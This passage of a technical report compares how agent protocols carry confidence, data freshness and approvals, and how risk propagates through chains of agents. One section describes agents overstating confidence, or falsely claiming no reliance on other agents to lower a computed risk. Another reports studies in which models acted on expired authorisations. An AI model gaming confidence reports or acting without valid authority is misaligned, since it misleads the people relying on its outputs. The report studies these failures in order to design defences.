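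All of this is deferral, because the agent keeps the task and gets one answer. A2A has no state for handing over a task. The remote agent can reject a task partway through if it finds it can't continue, or end it as failed. The client can then give the work to a person or another agent. The successor receives the artifacts, the last status message and the message history.

The history may be incomplete. A client can ask for a maximum number of recent messages, and the remote agent's server may return fewer. If a customer's chat has 40 messages and the server returns the last 20, the successor won't see a promise made in the fifth. The successor also can't look up what the first agent intended to do next, because A2A is designed so that agents don't have to share their plans, memory or tools. The successor learns about unfinished steps only if the first agent wrote them down.

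A2A also doesn't require the first agent to wait until somebody has accepted the task before ending it. The task can end as "failed" while the customer is still waiting in the chat and nobody has taken over. An automated car, by contrast, needs evidence that its driver has taken control before it stops driving.

### How MCP marks the age of data

MCP connects an agent to servers, which are programs that offer tools and resources. A tool does something on request, such as paying a refund or searching a database. A resource is data the agent can read, such as a file. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building with the protocol.

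The July version of MCP added a required freshness field to resources and to a server's lists of tools, prompts and resources. The field gives how long, in milliseconds, the client may keep using a stored copy. In one MCP example, the value is 300,000, or five minutes.

The server sets this number without information about how the client will use the data. Five minutes is too long for the shop's refund decision, which falls below its threshold after about two minutes, so the agent needs its own shorter limit. The protocol describes the field as a hint for caching and reducing repeated requests, and deciding whether a payment may go out is a more demanding use.

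Tool results have no field for a freshness limit. An agent that receives the account as a resource gets a freshness limit with it, but an agent that receives the same data from a "check account" tool gets one only if the tool's developer has added it to the output.

In the Model Context Protocol, a resource can also have an optional timestamp for when it last changed. Like the source timestamp in OPC UA, it can be old even when the data is current. The same set of optional annotations includes priority, a number from 0 to 1 for how important the data is, where 1 means that the receiver effectively needs it. A careless developer could mistake this number for confidence.

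Clients can also ask for a notice when a particular resource changes. The shop's agent could then learn at 14:05 that a colleague had just refunded the customer by hand. But notices can get lost. The July version removed the redelivery of messages after a broken connection, as well as the "ping" message that let one side check whether the other was still responding. After a break, the agent can't assume the account is unchanged just because no notice arrived, so it should read the account again. The freshness limit restricts how long a client that missed a notice keeps using an old copy.

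A broken connection also loses any request in progress, and the client has to resend it under a new identifier. A tool that pays refunds should therefore require something like an order number, so that it can detect the repeated request.

### Which signals have a field

The table compares the two protocols on seven signals a receiver might want. "Free metadata" means the sender can attach the information under a name of its choice, or include it in a tool's output, but the protocol does not define its meaning and receivers may ignore it.

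| Signal | A2A version 1 | MCP 2026-07-28 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Free metadata | Free metadata |
| How the sender obtained the confidence | Free metadata | Free metadata |
| Conditions | Free metadata | Free metadata |
| Time of observation | Free metadata; an official example extension adds the time of the message or artifact | Free metadata; a standard field gives the last change to a resource |
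| Expiry | Free metadata | Standard field for resources and lists; free metadata for tool results |
| Withdrawal of an earlier result | Absent once the task has ended | Standard change notice for resources; absent for tool results |
| Escalation to a person | Standard state for requesting input, which a program may answer | Standard request for input, with rules for how to ask a user |

A2A and MCP both have standard fields for reporting progress, and MCP also has some for the age of data. Neither has a standard field for how likely a result is to be right or what the result depends on.

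A receiver also needs to know who sent each result to keep a record of each sender's accuracy, and this can be hard to establish. MCP servers should put their name and version on every result. But Model Context Protocol's *mcp types*, the documentation of the official Python library, describes this value as self-reported and unverified, and tells developers never to base behaviour or security on it. A server with a poor record could give another name, so the receiver would have to tie its record to something harder to change, such as the address it connected to.

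### Adding fields by extension

Anyone can define and publish an A2A extension, according to Google's *A2A Extensions*. Each extension has a web address as its identifier and can fix the names and meanings of entries in the free-form metadata. The remote agent lists the extensions it supports in its Agent Card, and the client names the ones it wants in its request. Extensions can also add new states, according to the A2A Protocol documentation, so one could introduce "handed over" or "withdrawn". None of the four official examples adds a state. One adds timestamps to messages and artifacts, mainly to demonstrate how extensions work, and another helps developers trace a request from agent to agent.

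Suppose the shop and the payment company agree on an extension for findings about duplicate payments. The payment company's agent reads the records a second time at 14:19, after the shop has answered its question, and attaches five entries to its result:

| Entry | Value | What the shop's agent does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.97 | Compares it with its own threshold of 0.95 |
| Method | 388 of 400 past findings of this kind proved right | Accepts the 0.97 as a measured frequency |
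| Conditions | Two payments for one order and no refund | Reads the account again just before paying |
| Time of observation | 14:19 | Counts the age of the finding from here |
| Valid until | 14:21 | Asks again if it hasn't paid by then |

The last entry is right for this shop but not for every receiver, because its two-minute limit is based on a loss of 400 for a wrong refund. Another shop that loses only 100 has a threshold of 0.80 and could use the same finding for about 19 minutes. As with a status flag, a sender that chooses the expiry time is making an assumption about the receiver's costs. Sending the time of observation and the expected rate of change would let each shop calculate its own limit. A fixed expiry time is still useful when the sender knows of one, such as the hour when a refund policy changes.

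The payment company also has to decide whether to require the extension. If it does, a client that doesn't declare support for the extension gets an error, which shuts out customers who use such clients. The documentation of A2A's Go library, pkg.go.dev's *a2a* (2026), lists this error. If the extension is optional, older clients can ignore the five entries and treat the finding as one that never expires, which leaves the least careful customers unprotected.

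Two proposals would add more information to such messages. Pramana gives each of an agent's claims a type and attaches steps for verifying it. In the duplicate payment case, "the account shows two payments" and "the customer placed only one order" need different checks. An agent can verify the first by reading the account again, but may have to ask the customer about the second. A receiver that gets the verification steps with the claim can rely less on the sender's self-assessment.

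The Agent Operating System proposal represents confidence as a vector of eight parts and gives statements of trust an expiry date. Unlike a single figure, the separate parts can show which aspect is uncertain. But the rule for acting alone needs one probability, so a receiver of any such vector also needs a rule for combining its parts. If all eight parts are 0.95, a receiver that takes the lowest gets 0.95, while one that treats them as probabilities of independent steps that must all succeed multiplies them and gets 0.66. With a threshold between 0.67 and 0.95, the first would pay a refund and the second would send it to review.

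### Whether confidence belongs in the standard

The main objection to a standard confidence field is that the same number can mean different things. One agent's 0.96 may be a measured success rate, and another's may be a guess that the model produced when asked. A shared field would make it easy for a program to treat the two alike. With free-form metadata, the developer at least has to find out what the sender means before writing code that depends on it.

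Developers of both protocols also have reason to keep them small. Every required field adds work for everyone who builds a client or server, and mistakes are slow to remove. Under the policy that MCP adopted in July, any feature, including a badly defined confidence field, would stay in the specification for at least twelve months after the maintainers marked it for removal.

Companies may not want to reveal what their agents' decisions depend on. If a payment company listed "fraud score below 30" as a condition for its agent's decision, it would help fraudsters stay under 30. A2A's principle of opaque agents protects such information but still allows them to state some conditions. The leader of a truck platoon can guarantee its maximum speed error without revealing how its software works. A payment agent could list only conditions the shop can check itself, such as the absence of an earlier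 refund.

Standard fields replace a large number of private agreements. If 20 shops use 50 remote agents and each pair agrees on its own metadata, they need up to 1,000 agreements. With one shared definition, each of the 70 developers implements it once. Private agreements are also impossible when an agent finds another through its Agent Card and gives it a task minutes later, which A2A is partly designed to allow. Information without a standard name is then likely to go unread.

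These arguments are stronger for some signals than for others. Observation and expiry times mean the same thing to every receiver, provided that the clocks agree, but the meaning of a confidence figure depends on how the sender obtained it. The four industrial standards have fields or rules for age and status but none for probability, and so far the same is true of MCP. It would be sensible to standardise observation times and the withdrawal of results first, and to add a confidence field only if senders must also state the method and the number of past cases behind the figure.

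Such an entry would still be the sender's own claim. Kang and Diponegoro describe ERC-8004, a draft standard for agents that use the Ethereum blockchain, which records assessments by others instead. It provides one public register where others can leave signed scores for an agent and later revoke them, and another for the findings of independent validators. A score for an agent's past service is not the probability that its next answer is right, but a receiver could check whether an agent that reports 0.97 has received good scores before. The register also has a function for withdrawing scores, which A2A lacks for its results.

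### When the protocols could change

Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had yet published an A2A extension for human escalation or the other features they looked for, although the protocol allows such extensions. They expected the gap to narrow considerably within 6 to 12 months (by December 2026 to June 2027), mostly through extensions. Their estimate assumes that the protocols keep developing at the pace they had observed. They based it partly on ERC-8004, which added reputation scores within about six months of other researchers pointing out that they were missing.

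MCP's maintainers now plan to publish a version every March and September and to stop accepting new features two and a half months before each release. The cutoff for the 30 March 2027 version is therefore mid-January. A proposal for a freshness limit on tool results that missed this cutoff would have to wait for the next version, scheduled for 28 September 2027.

Extensions to MCP don't have to follow that calendar. In November 2026, a working group published a draft extension for sending files and said it expected to finish by the end of the year. The extension is optional and works with the July version. A file can come with a digest, a short code computed from its contents, and a tool can require one. If the shop sends a receipt this way, the payment company's server can recompute the code to check whether the file changed on the way, but not whether the receipt is genuine.

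## How confidence passes through chains of agents

An agent often works from another agent's output without knowing how doubtful that output was. Suppose a customer bought two lamps in separate orders and writes, "Please refund the last one." The shop's intake agent has to decide whether this means the order placed last or the one delivered last. It gives a 55% probability to the order placed last, order B, and tells the payments agent to refund order B. The payments agent finds that the customer paid for order B, that it hasn't been refunded and that the amount is within the agent's refund limit, so it reports a confidence of 0.97.

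The payments agent's 0.97 may be calibrated for its own step, but the refund is right only if the intake agent also read the request correctly. The probability of both is about 0.55 × 0.97 = 0.53. If a wrong refund loses 400, paying costs about 187 on average, compared with 20 for a review. The payments agent pays anyway because 0.97 is above the threshold of 0.95.

In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term "confidence laundering" for cases where an agent turns an uncertain choice into a well-formed instruction, which the next agent then trusts more than it should. In their example, an agent chooses among three search queries. It sends the first query whether it gives the three probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 or of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, so any estimate of doubt based only on the query's text must be the same in both cases.

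The receiving agent can do better if it has more information. If the intake agent had forwarded the customer's own words, the payments agent could have noticed that "the last one" is ambiguous. A note giving both readings and their probabilities would also have helped, because the payments agent could then have asked the customer which order they meant.

### How much doubt survives a message

Shi and colleagues tested how well a receiver can recover a sender's doubt. A small language model, Qwen-1.5B, used web search to answer questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several sources. It answered each question 20 times. If the answers varied widely in meaning, the researchers labeled the question highly uncertain. A separate program then tried to predict this label from what the model passed on.

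| What the program received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| The answer and an uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| The answer and a written description of the doubt | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| The answer and data from the model's hidden state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

Shi and colleagues propose attaching information from the model's hidden state, the internal numbers from which it computes its next word, to the message. A small program could turn the hidden state into a risk score, or into a few vectors that the next model reads along with the text. The sender could also pass on part of its internal state directly. The richer versions require compatible models and access to the internals of both. They might suit a company that builds all its agents on one open model, but not a shop that uses a payment company's closed agent. Because people can't read the vectors,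 Shi and colleagues recommend adding a readable summary.

The accuracy figures look less impressive given how many questions were uncertain. In a breakdown of 600 questions by difficulty, 79% counted as highly uncertain. If the same labels applied in the main test, a program that always answered "uncertain" would have been right 79% of the time, which is better than the results for the answer alone and for the score, and equal to the result for the written description. The AUROC figures don't have this problem.

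The test also doesn't show that a single number is too little to convey doubt. The label comes from one number, the semantic entropy of the 20 answers, so a message containing that number would have been enough to predict the label. The main advantage of using the hidden state is that it doesn't require 20 runs for every question.

Finally, the label reflects how consistent the answers are, not whether they are right. The experiment therefore shows how much of the sender's doubt a receiver can recover, but not whether the final answers improve.

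### How risk builds up along a chain

Suppose one agent collects facts, a second analyses them and a third writes the decision. Each makes an error of its own in 10% of cases. If its input contains an error, it accepts the error 80% of the time and otherwise corrects it. The analyst's output is right if the analyst makes no error of its own and accepts none from the collector:

risk for the analyst = 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.10) ≈ 0.17

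risk for the writer = 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.17) ≈ 0.22

If each of the three agents reports confidence only in its own step, each reports 90%, but the final decision is right only 78% of the time. If a review costs 50 and a wrong decision costs 400, the receiver skips the review only when the reported confidence is above 87.5%. It would therefore act on the reported 90% and lose about 90 per case on average, more than the 50 a review would have cost.

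The risk depends heavily on how often agents accept each other's errors:

| Upstream errors accepted | Risk after 1 agent | After 2 | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.65 |

If agents correct some of the errors they receive, the risk levels off. At 80% acceptance, it never rises above 0.36, however long the chain is.

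This calculation is a case of the noisy-OR rule. If an agent has its own error probability u and several inputs with risks r₁, r₂ and so on, and accepts errors in them with probabilities a₁, a₂ and so on, its risk is:

r = 1 − (1 − u) × (1 − a₁r₁) × (1 − a₂r₂) × …

The rule is much older than language-model agents. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1988 book by Judea Pearl for it and lists two 2026 methods that apply it to groups of agents. HalluProp estimates the risk before the agents start, partly from how well their roles fit the question. The form with acceptance probabilities comes from *PropUQ-MAS* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

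Liu and colleagues illustrate it with a school maths problem. Four painters work 3/8 of a day, every day for three weeks, and the question is how many hours each painter worked. The answer is 9 hours a day for 21 days, or 189 hours. One agent gets this right, but two others divide by the number of painters and get 47.25. A fourth agent, which has to combine the answers, follows the two wrong ones and puts its own risk of error at only 0.10.

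| Agent | Answer | Risk | Accepted by the fourth agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 47.25 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Science | 47.25 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Code | 189 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The noisy-OR rule raises the fourth agent's risk from 0.10 to 0.47, enough for most receivers to check the answer.

The rule would also give 0.47 if the two agents that agreed had been right, because it doesn't use the content of the answers. It counts each additional input as another possible source of error. In the earlier example, an analyst with one collector has a risk of 0.17. Adding a second, equally reliable collector raises the risk to 0.24, even if both report the same facts. Agreement between independent sources should normally lower the risk.

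The formula also assumes that errors in different inputs are independent of each other and of the agent's own errors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading context can break this assumption by making an agent both more likely to err and more likely to accept errors. Ganguly and colleagues object that a higher upstream risk can never lower the receiver's risk in this formula. The outcome also depends on the receiver, which may catch an upstream error or replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

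### Attaching confidence and verification to a result

Agents can only apply such a rule if they receive each other's confidence. In *LDP*, Prakash (2026) proposes the LLM Delegate Protocol (LDP), an alternative to A2A for agents built on language models. It has standard fields for sharing confidence. Each result comes with a record of which agent and model version produced it, along with a confidence score and how it was obtained, such as 0.84 by self-report. The record also states whether anyone verified the result and whether it passed.

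Prakash tested the record on 15 tasks in which a model had to combine the opinions of three agents into one decision. The agents ran on small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the decisions from 1 to 10.

| Information about the three agents | Average decision quality | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate confidence and verification | 7.65 | 1.21 |
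| None | 7.85 | 1.84 |
| One agent's confidence inflated to 0.99 and marked as verified | 6.85 | 2.66 |

Accurate information brought no measurable benefit. The average was slightly lower with it than without it, but the difference was well within chance (p = 0.47). Prakash concludes that unverified confidence can be worse than none, and that this supports LDP's decision to include verification fields.

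The experiment doesn't support the second part of that conclusion. The misleading report already had a verification field, which marked the result as passed. To show that the field helps, Prakash would have needed to test the inflated 0.99 with an accurate "not verified". The test suggests that a false verification mark can mislead a receiver along with a false score, much as false data on Qantas 72 carried a valid flag.

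Even the harm is uncertain. The gap between 7.85 and 6.85 is about 1.2 standard errors if the groups are treated as independent, and differences of that size often arise by chance. Prakash gives no p-value for it. With the same spread of ratings, a study would need about 80 tasks per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point difference. If all conditions used the same 15 tasks, a task-by-task comparison might be more precise.

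A more useful verification field would identify who did the check, what they checked and when. "Passed" could mean that the same model reread its answer, or that a separate program compared the refund with the account at 14:19. With these details, the receiver could give the two checks very different weight. A signature from the checker would also prevent the sender from filling in the field itself.

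### Estimating risk over the whole chain

Several methods from 2026 calculate the risk from the agents' full exchange, so the receiver doesn't have to rely on the last agent's confidence.

PropUQ-MAS applies the noisy-OR rule after every message. It estimates each agent's own risk from its stated confidence or its token probabilities, then prompts the agent to report how much it relied on each input. In tests by Liu and colleagues, agents that received a wrong answer repeated the error in 5% of cases when they reported very little reliance on it, and in 97% when they reported very high reliance.

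The acceptance figures nevertheless contributed little to the result. When Liu and colleagues assumed that agents accepted every error, the AUROC for one model fell by only 0.003 to 0.015 in eight of nine settings. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from including upstream risk at all. For final answers, the median improvement over the last agent's own signal was 7.3% in AUROC, which would raise 0.60 to about 0.64. (The 6.1% in the abstract is the average for intermediate agents.)

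The results varied widely. Using one model's stated confidence, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.79 for medical questions passed along a chain, but using token probabilities, it fell from 0.56 to 0.54 for maths problems in another arrangement. When Ganguly and colleagues ran their own implementation on smaller models, its AUROC ranged from 0.38, worse than chance, to 0.89. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, so a receiver would have to check calibration separately before comparing an estimated risk with a threshold.

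*UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses groups of agents that discuss a question over several rounds. Li and colleagues found that such discussions could make the final answer more accurate but the usual confidence measures less reliable. Their method therefore averages the confidence of all the answers in the discussion. It measures confidence as the logarithm of an answer's probability, which is negative and closer to zero for more probable answers.

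When an agent revises its answer, UMAS gives the new confidence more weight if the other agents were more confident than this agent had been. Suppose an agent's confidence was −20 and its revised answer scores −8. If the other agent's confidence was −10, UMAS gives the new score a weight of 0.62, and the revising agent's confidence rises to −12.5. If the other agent's confidence was −30, the weight is 0.38, and the revising agent's confidence rises only to −15.5.

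On five benchmarks with two models, UMAS's average AUROC (on a scale from 0 to 100) was 10.5 points higher than that of the best competing method. About two thirds of that gain came from averaging over the whole discussion, and the rest came from the weighting. Li and colleagues also used UMAS to choose between answers. They ran the whole discussion five times instead of once and kept the answer with the lowest uncertainty, which raised accuracy by 5.5 to 12.6 points on two benchmarks.

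Ganguly and colleagues take a third approach with IE-Prop, which learns from past runs with known outcomes. For each message, it estimates how the exchange changes the receiver's risk of error if the sender was right and if the sender was wrong, then weights the two effects by the sender's estimated risk. The method can therefore account for receivers that correct a sender's mistake and for receivers that introduce their own. On medical questions where the upstream answer was correct, its estimates still distinguished receivers that answered correctly from those that didn't, with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.88 depending on the model.

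| | PropUQ-MAS | UMAS | IE-Prop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate available | After each message | After the discussion | After the run |
| Input needed | Each agent's own risk and its reported reliance on others | Token probabilities | Graded past runs and the full messages |
| Benchmarks | Maths, medicine, programming | General knowledge, maths, medicine, programming | Maths, medicine, questions about web pages |
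| Reported gain in AUROC | Median of 7.3% over the last agent's own signal | 10.5 points over the best competing method | About 5 points over a model that reads only the last agent's output |
| Extra cost | About 0.2 seconds per question | About 0.1 milliseconds per question | Grading past runs, training and an extra model |

The gains are measured against different baselines, so they don't show which method is best. All three take little computation compared with methods that repeat the work. On medical questions, MATU, which compares several runs of the whole group, took 41 seconds per question and reached an AUROC of 0.72. PropUQ-MAS with token probabilities took 1.3 seconds and reached 0.84.

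None of the methods reliably detects an error that all the agents share. Li and colleagues say that UMAS can't flag a mistake when every agent is confident in it, because no agent disagrees.

### Pausing a chain before the end

A system that has an estimate after each message can also stop the work early. HASSUM, another method from 2026, pauses a chain when an intermediate answer looks unreliable.

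The best place for a check depends on what happens after it. Suppose a reviewer can check one output in the three-agent chain and correct every error in it. A check after the collector leaves a final risk of 17%, because the analyst and the writer can still make errors. A check after the analyst leaves 10%, and one after the writer leaves none. If the final decision is as easy to check as the collected facts, it is better to check at the end. An earlier check makes sense if the later steps are expensive or can't be undone, or if an error is easier to find before other agents have built on it.

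Unnecessary pauses can also be a problem. In the same chain, 172 of 1,000 analyses are wrong. A signal that flags 60% of the wrong analyses and 20% of the correct ones stops the chain 269 times, 166 of them for correct analyses. Coding agents had the same problem when their confidence fell almost as much on successful runs as on failed ones.

### Why a sender may overstate its confidence

The calculations so far assume that agents report their confidence honestly. Agents that work for the same owner have little reason to misreport it, but a payment company's agent may earn money only when a shop acts on its findings. If two such agents are both right 90% of the time, but one reports 0.90 and the other 0.99, a shop that picks the higher figure will always choose the overconfident one. A company that keeps adjusting its agent to win more work may end up with one that overstates its confidence,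 without intending to.

Methods that combine reports can reward such behaviour. Under the noisy-OR rule, the writer in the three-agent chain can lower its risk from 0.22 to 0.10 by claiming that it relied on no other agent. UMAS gives more weight to a revision when the other agents are confident, and Li and colleagues leave open what happens when agents strategically misreport their confidence.

Economists call messages cheap talk if they are free to send and nobody can verify them. Crawford and Sobel analysed them in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their best-known example, the sender knows a value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the receiver chooses an action based on the sender's message. The receiver wants the action to match the value, while the sender wants it to be higher than the value by a fixed amount. Each loses the square of the distance between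 the chosen action and the one they prefer.

If the sender wants an action 0.10 too high, the receiver can't trust exact reports, because the sender would add 0.10 to each one. But the sender can still credibly report whether the value is below or above 0.30. The receiver then chooses the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the value is exactly 0.30, the sender wants 0.40, which is equally far from both actions. It prefers 0.15 when the value is lower and 0.65 when it is higher, so it gains nothing by lying about the range. If the sender wants an action 0.25 or more too high, its messages convey nothing.

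If the value is the probability that a finding is right, this suggests that a slightly biased agent can still usefully report "low" or "high", but that its 0.97 means no more than "high". An agent that gains whenever the shop acts, whatever the true probability, is much more biased. It would always send whichever message leads the shop to act, so the shop can learn nothing from its messages.

### Track records, penalties and independent checks

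A track record lets the receiver compare reports with outcomes. Suppose an agent reports 0.97 confidence in every finding but is right only 90% of the time. Over 100 findings, it will make about 10 errors instead of the expected 3. If the 0.97 were accurate, the chance of 10 or more errors would be less than one in a thousand. The receiver can then treat the agent's 0.97 as 0.90, or stop using the agent.

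However, the shop has to learn the outcomes, and in a chain it also has to know which agent caused an error. In 55% of the wrong decisions in the three-agent example, the writer made no error of its own but accepted one from an earlier agent. Blaming only the last agent would be unfair to it and would miss the other agents' errors, so the shop needs to keep each agent's output and a note of where that output came from. Records also fail if an agent can start again under a new name, or if it builds a good record on small refunds and then misreports a large one.

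Penalties make false reports expensive. Suppose the payment company earns 5 for each finding the shop acts on and pays 100 if the finding turns out to be wrong. If p is the probability that the finding is right, the company expects to gain from a confident report only if 5 is more than (1 − p) × 100, so p must be above 0.95. The shop has the same threshold because its review cost of 20 and its loss of 400 are in the same ratio as the fee and the penalty.

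A penalty of 50 would lower the company's threshold to 0.90, so the shop would get findings it should have reviewed. A penalty of 500 would raise the threshold to 0.99, so the company would hold back findings the shop could have used. If the shop discovers only a quarter of the errors, the penalty has to be 400 to have the same effect as 100.

Payment by squared error, which Hathidara used as a training reward, deters large exaggerations of confidence much better than small ones, and a small one is often enough to clear a threshold. An agent that is 90% sure loses on average only 0.25% of the maximum payment by reporting 95%. If the exaggeration earns it a fee of 5, the maximum payment would have to be over 2,000 to make honesty worthwhile. For an agent that is 70% sure and would also report 95%, the maximum would only have to be over 80.

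An independent check doesn't depend on the sender's honesty. Suppose a checker finds 80% of the errors in the three-agent chain and never rejects a correct decision. Of 1,000 decisions, 224 are wrong and the checker catches 179 of them, so 5.5% of the decisions it passes are wrong. If the checker uses the same model as the agents, it may share their mistakes. If it therefore can't detect half of the errors and finds 80% of the rest, it catches only 90, and 15% of the decisions it passes are wrong.

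The checker also needs a reason to be honest. If the payment company hires the checker and pays it for each approval, the checker has much the same incentive as the company's own agent. The shop can avoid this by choosing the checker itself, or by having its own program read the account before the money goes out. For the lamp refund, though, the account can't show which order the customer meant, so the shop has to ask the customer.

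## Approvals and payment mandates that expire

Even a customer's clear approval can go out of date before anyone acts on it. Suppose a shopper asks an agent to find a reading lamp. At 14:00 the agent proposes one for $180, with a confidence of 0.97 that it suits the request, and the shopper approves. The agent then waits for a slow voucher service and doesn't place the order until 14:40, when the price has risen to $230. The agent was right to be confident in its choice of lamp, but the shopper never approved the new price.

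Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, or TOCTOU. A program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts as if the check still held. The usual fix is to make the check and the action atomic, so that nothing can happen between them. This is hard with agents because the model has to read the result of one step before choosing the next, and a person's approval may come hours before the action.

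### How often agents act on outdated checks

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, counted the tasks in which such failures could occur. They took 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, travel, messaging and office accounts, and kept the 66 that needed at least two steps. In 56 of these, an early step reads something, such as a calendar, and a later step assumes it hasn't changed. The count doesn't measure how often the information would change between the two steps.

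They then tested three defences on an agent built on GPT-4o:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewrite the user's request to discourage separate checks and actions | Plans with a gap fell from 55 to 53 |
| Watch for risky pairs of steps | The monitor caught 14% of the agent's risky plans |
| Combine a risky pair into one tool call | The average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the messaging tasks |

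With all three defences, the share of completed runs with a vulnerability reportedly fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to five. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the manual count, which found a gap in 55 of 66 plans (83%). The lower figure may include only the gaps the monitor detected. Combining the steps had the clearest effect, but it works only for pairs the monitor recognises.

Agents that operate web pages have a similar gap. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes how an agent plans a click from a snapshot of the page and applies it to the live page later. If a new banner has moved the buttons, the click can land on the wrong one. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a study of ten open-source browser agents found the problem common and exploitable on many real websites.

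Shraga and colleagues used simulations to measure the effect of delay alone. They kept each proposed action fixed and repeated the same check on later states of the system. In a simulated sensor network, the result had changed for nearly half of the proposals after one step, and the share hardly rose after that, so acting in two steps instead of eight would have gained little. In a simulated online marketplace, the share rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight, so acting sooner would have helped. Both figures include refusals that had turned into approvals.

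Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, studied what happens when the approval itself changes. He found 17 security advisories for three agent products. In 12, the approval had never covered the agent's action. In the other five, the approval remained usable after the facts behind it changed, for instance after someone rewrote an approved script.

He also gave five models 18 tasks in which an approval or another required fact could change before the agent acted. The prompt stated the authorisation rule. When a notice of the change arrived in time, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models avoided nearly all unauthorised actions, while Qwen and Gemma avoided fewer. Without a notice, all five usually completed the task without authority, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the change.

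Sometimes the change comes too late for the agent to notice. In 23 runs with LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, it came between the model's last turn and execution. The standard toolkit made 28 unauthorised changes, and a version with an added check blocked them all. The program that carries out the action therefore has to check the approval itself.

### Four ways to stop an outdated approval

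The simplest remedy is an expiry time. The shopper's approval expires at 14:15, so the shop checks its own clock and refuses the order that arrives at 14:40. This needs no extra messages, and DDS deletes old sensor readings the same way. However, the approval would still cover an order at 14:10, even if the price had risen at 14:05. A shop whose clock is ten minutes slow would also accept the approval until 14:25.

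With a lease, the agent has to keep renewing its permission. An approval service might grant permission for five minutes at a time, with the agent asking to renew it every two minutes. If the shopper cancels, the service refuses the next renewal. If the agent crashes, the lease lapses and another agent can take over the task.

A version check tests whether something has changed. The shop gives the lamp's offer a version number and increases that number with every change. The $180 offer might be version 7 and the $230 offer version 8. The agent's order includes the condition "only if the offer is still version 7". The shop compares the version numbers and records the order in one atomic step, so the price can't change after the comparison but before the order is recorded.

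That check can't detect a cancelled approval, because cancelling doesn't change the offer. The shop therefore has to check the approval as well, and Santos-Grueiro shows that two separate checks can still give the wrong answer. Suppose the shopper approves $180, then $230, and then cancels only the second approval. One check finds that the first approval is still live, and the other finds that the second matches the current price of $230. Both checks pass, although no live approval covers $230.

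His solution requires one approval that meets every condition at the moment of action. If the approval and the offer belong to different companies, the approval service issues a single-use reservation for the exact purchase, with a short expiry time. The shop uses up the reservation in the same step that records the order. In tests on a desktop computer and cloud servers, the added checks took less than a millisecond on average, out of a total of about 50 milliseconds.

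Revoking a permission means withdrawing it before it expires. When the shopper cancels at 14:10, the approval service marks the approval as withdrawn and notifies the agent, the shop and the payment company. Each has to confirm receipt, and the service repeats the notice to any that don't. This is the fastest remedy when the notices arrive. But the service has to know everyone who relies on the approval, which is difficult if the agent has passed it on to another agent. A shop that is offline will also keep accepting the approval, so a revocable approval still needs an expiry time.

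### A paused agent wakes up late

A lease can fail when the agent that holds it pauses without crashing. When two support agents can handle the same double charge, for example, a 30-second lease can decide which of them may refund the customer. The lease service gives each lease a number, called a fencing token, that is one higher than the previous lease's.

| Time | What happens | Highest token the payment service has seen |
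|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | Agent A gets the lease with token 33 and reports to the payment service | 33 |
| 14:00:05 | A finds the duplicate payment and confirms that its lease has 25 seconds left | 33 |
| 14:00:06 | A's computer freezes | 33 |
| 14:00:30 | A's lease lapses | 33 |
| 14:00:31 | Agent B gets the lease with token 34 | 33 |
| 14:00:40 | B refunds the payment | 34 |
| 14:01:00 | A's computer resumes, and A sends its refund with token 33 | 34 |

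The payment service rejects A's refund because its token, 33, is lower than 34. Without the token, the customer would get the money twice. A checked its lease but froze between the check and the payment, then resumed at the next instruction. Checking again wouldn't remove the problem, since the computer could freeze after any check.

The token can also fail to prevent a duplicate refund. Suppose A resumes at 14:00:35, when B has the lease but hasn't yet contacted the payment service. The highest token the service has received is still 33, so it accepts A's refund. If B read the account at 14:00:33, before that refund, it pays again at 14:00:40 with token 34.

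The lease service can prevent this by sending the new token to the payment service before B starts work. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar rule, in which each request carries a number called an authority epoch and the enforcing program rejects any request whose epoch isn't current. A version check on the account would also stop the second refund, because A's payment would have changed the version that B read.

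A matching epoch number doesn't show that the refund is due. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* warns that the epoch can stay the same even when the approval for a particular request, or a condition it depends on, no longer holds.

### What an AP2 mandate fixes

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds signed approvals to purchases by agents. Google created it as an extension of protocols such as A2A and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for online authentication. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls these approvals "mandates". A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Each can be open, which sets limits for a later purchase, or closed, which approves one exact purchase.

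| | Open mandate | Closed mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout, checked by the shop | Permitted shops, items and quantities | The shop's signed checkout and its digest |
| Payment, checked by the wallet and payment companies | Limits such as a maximum amount, permitted payees and a range of payment dates | Exact amount, payee, card and the same digest |

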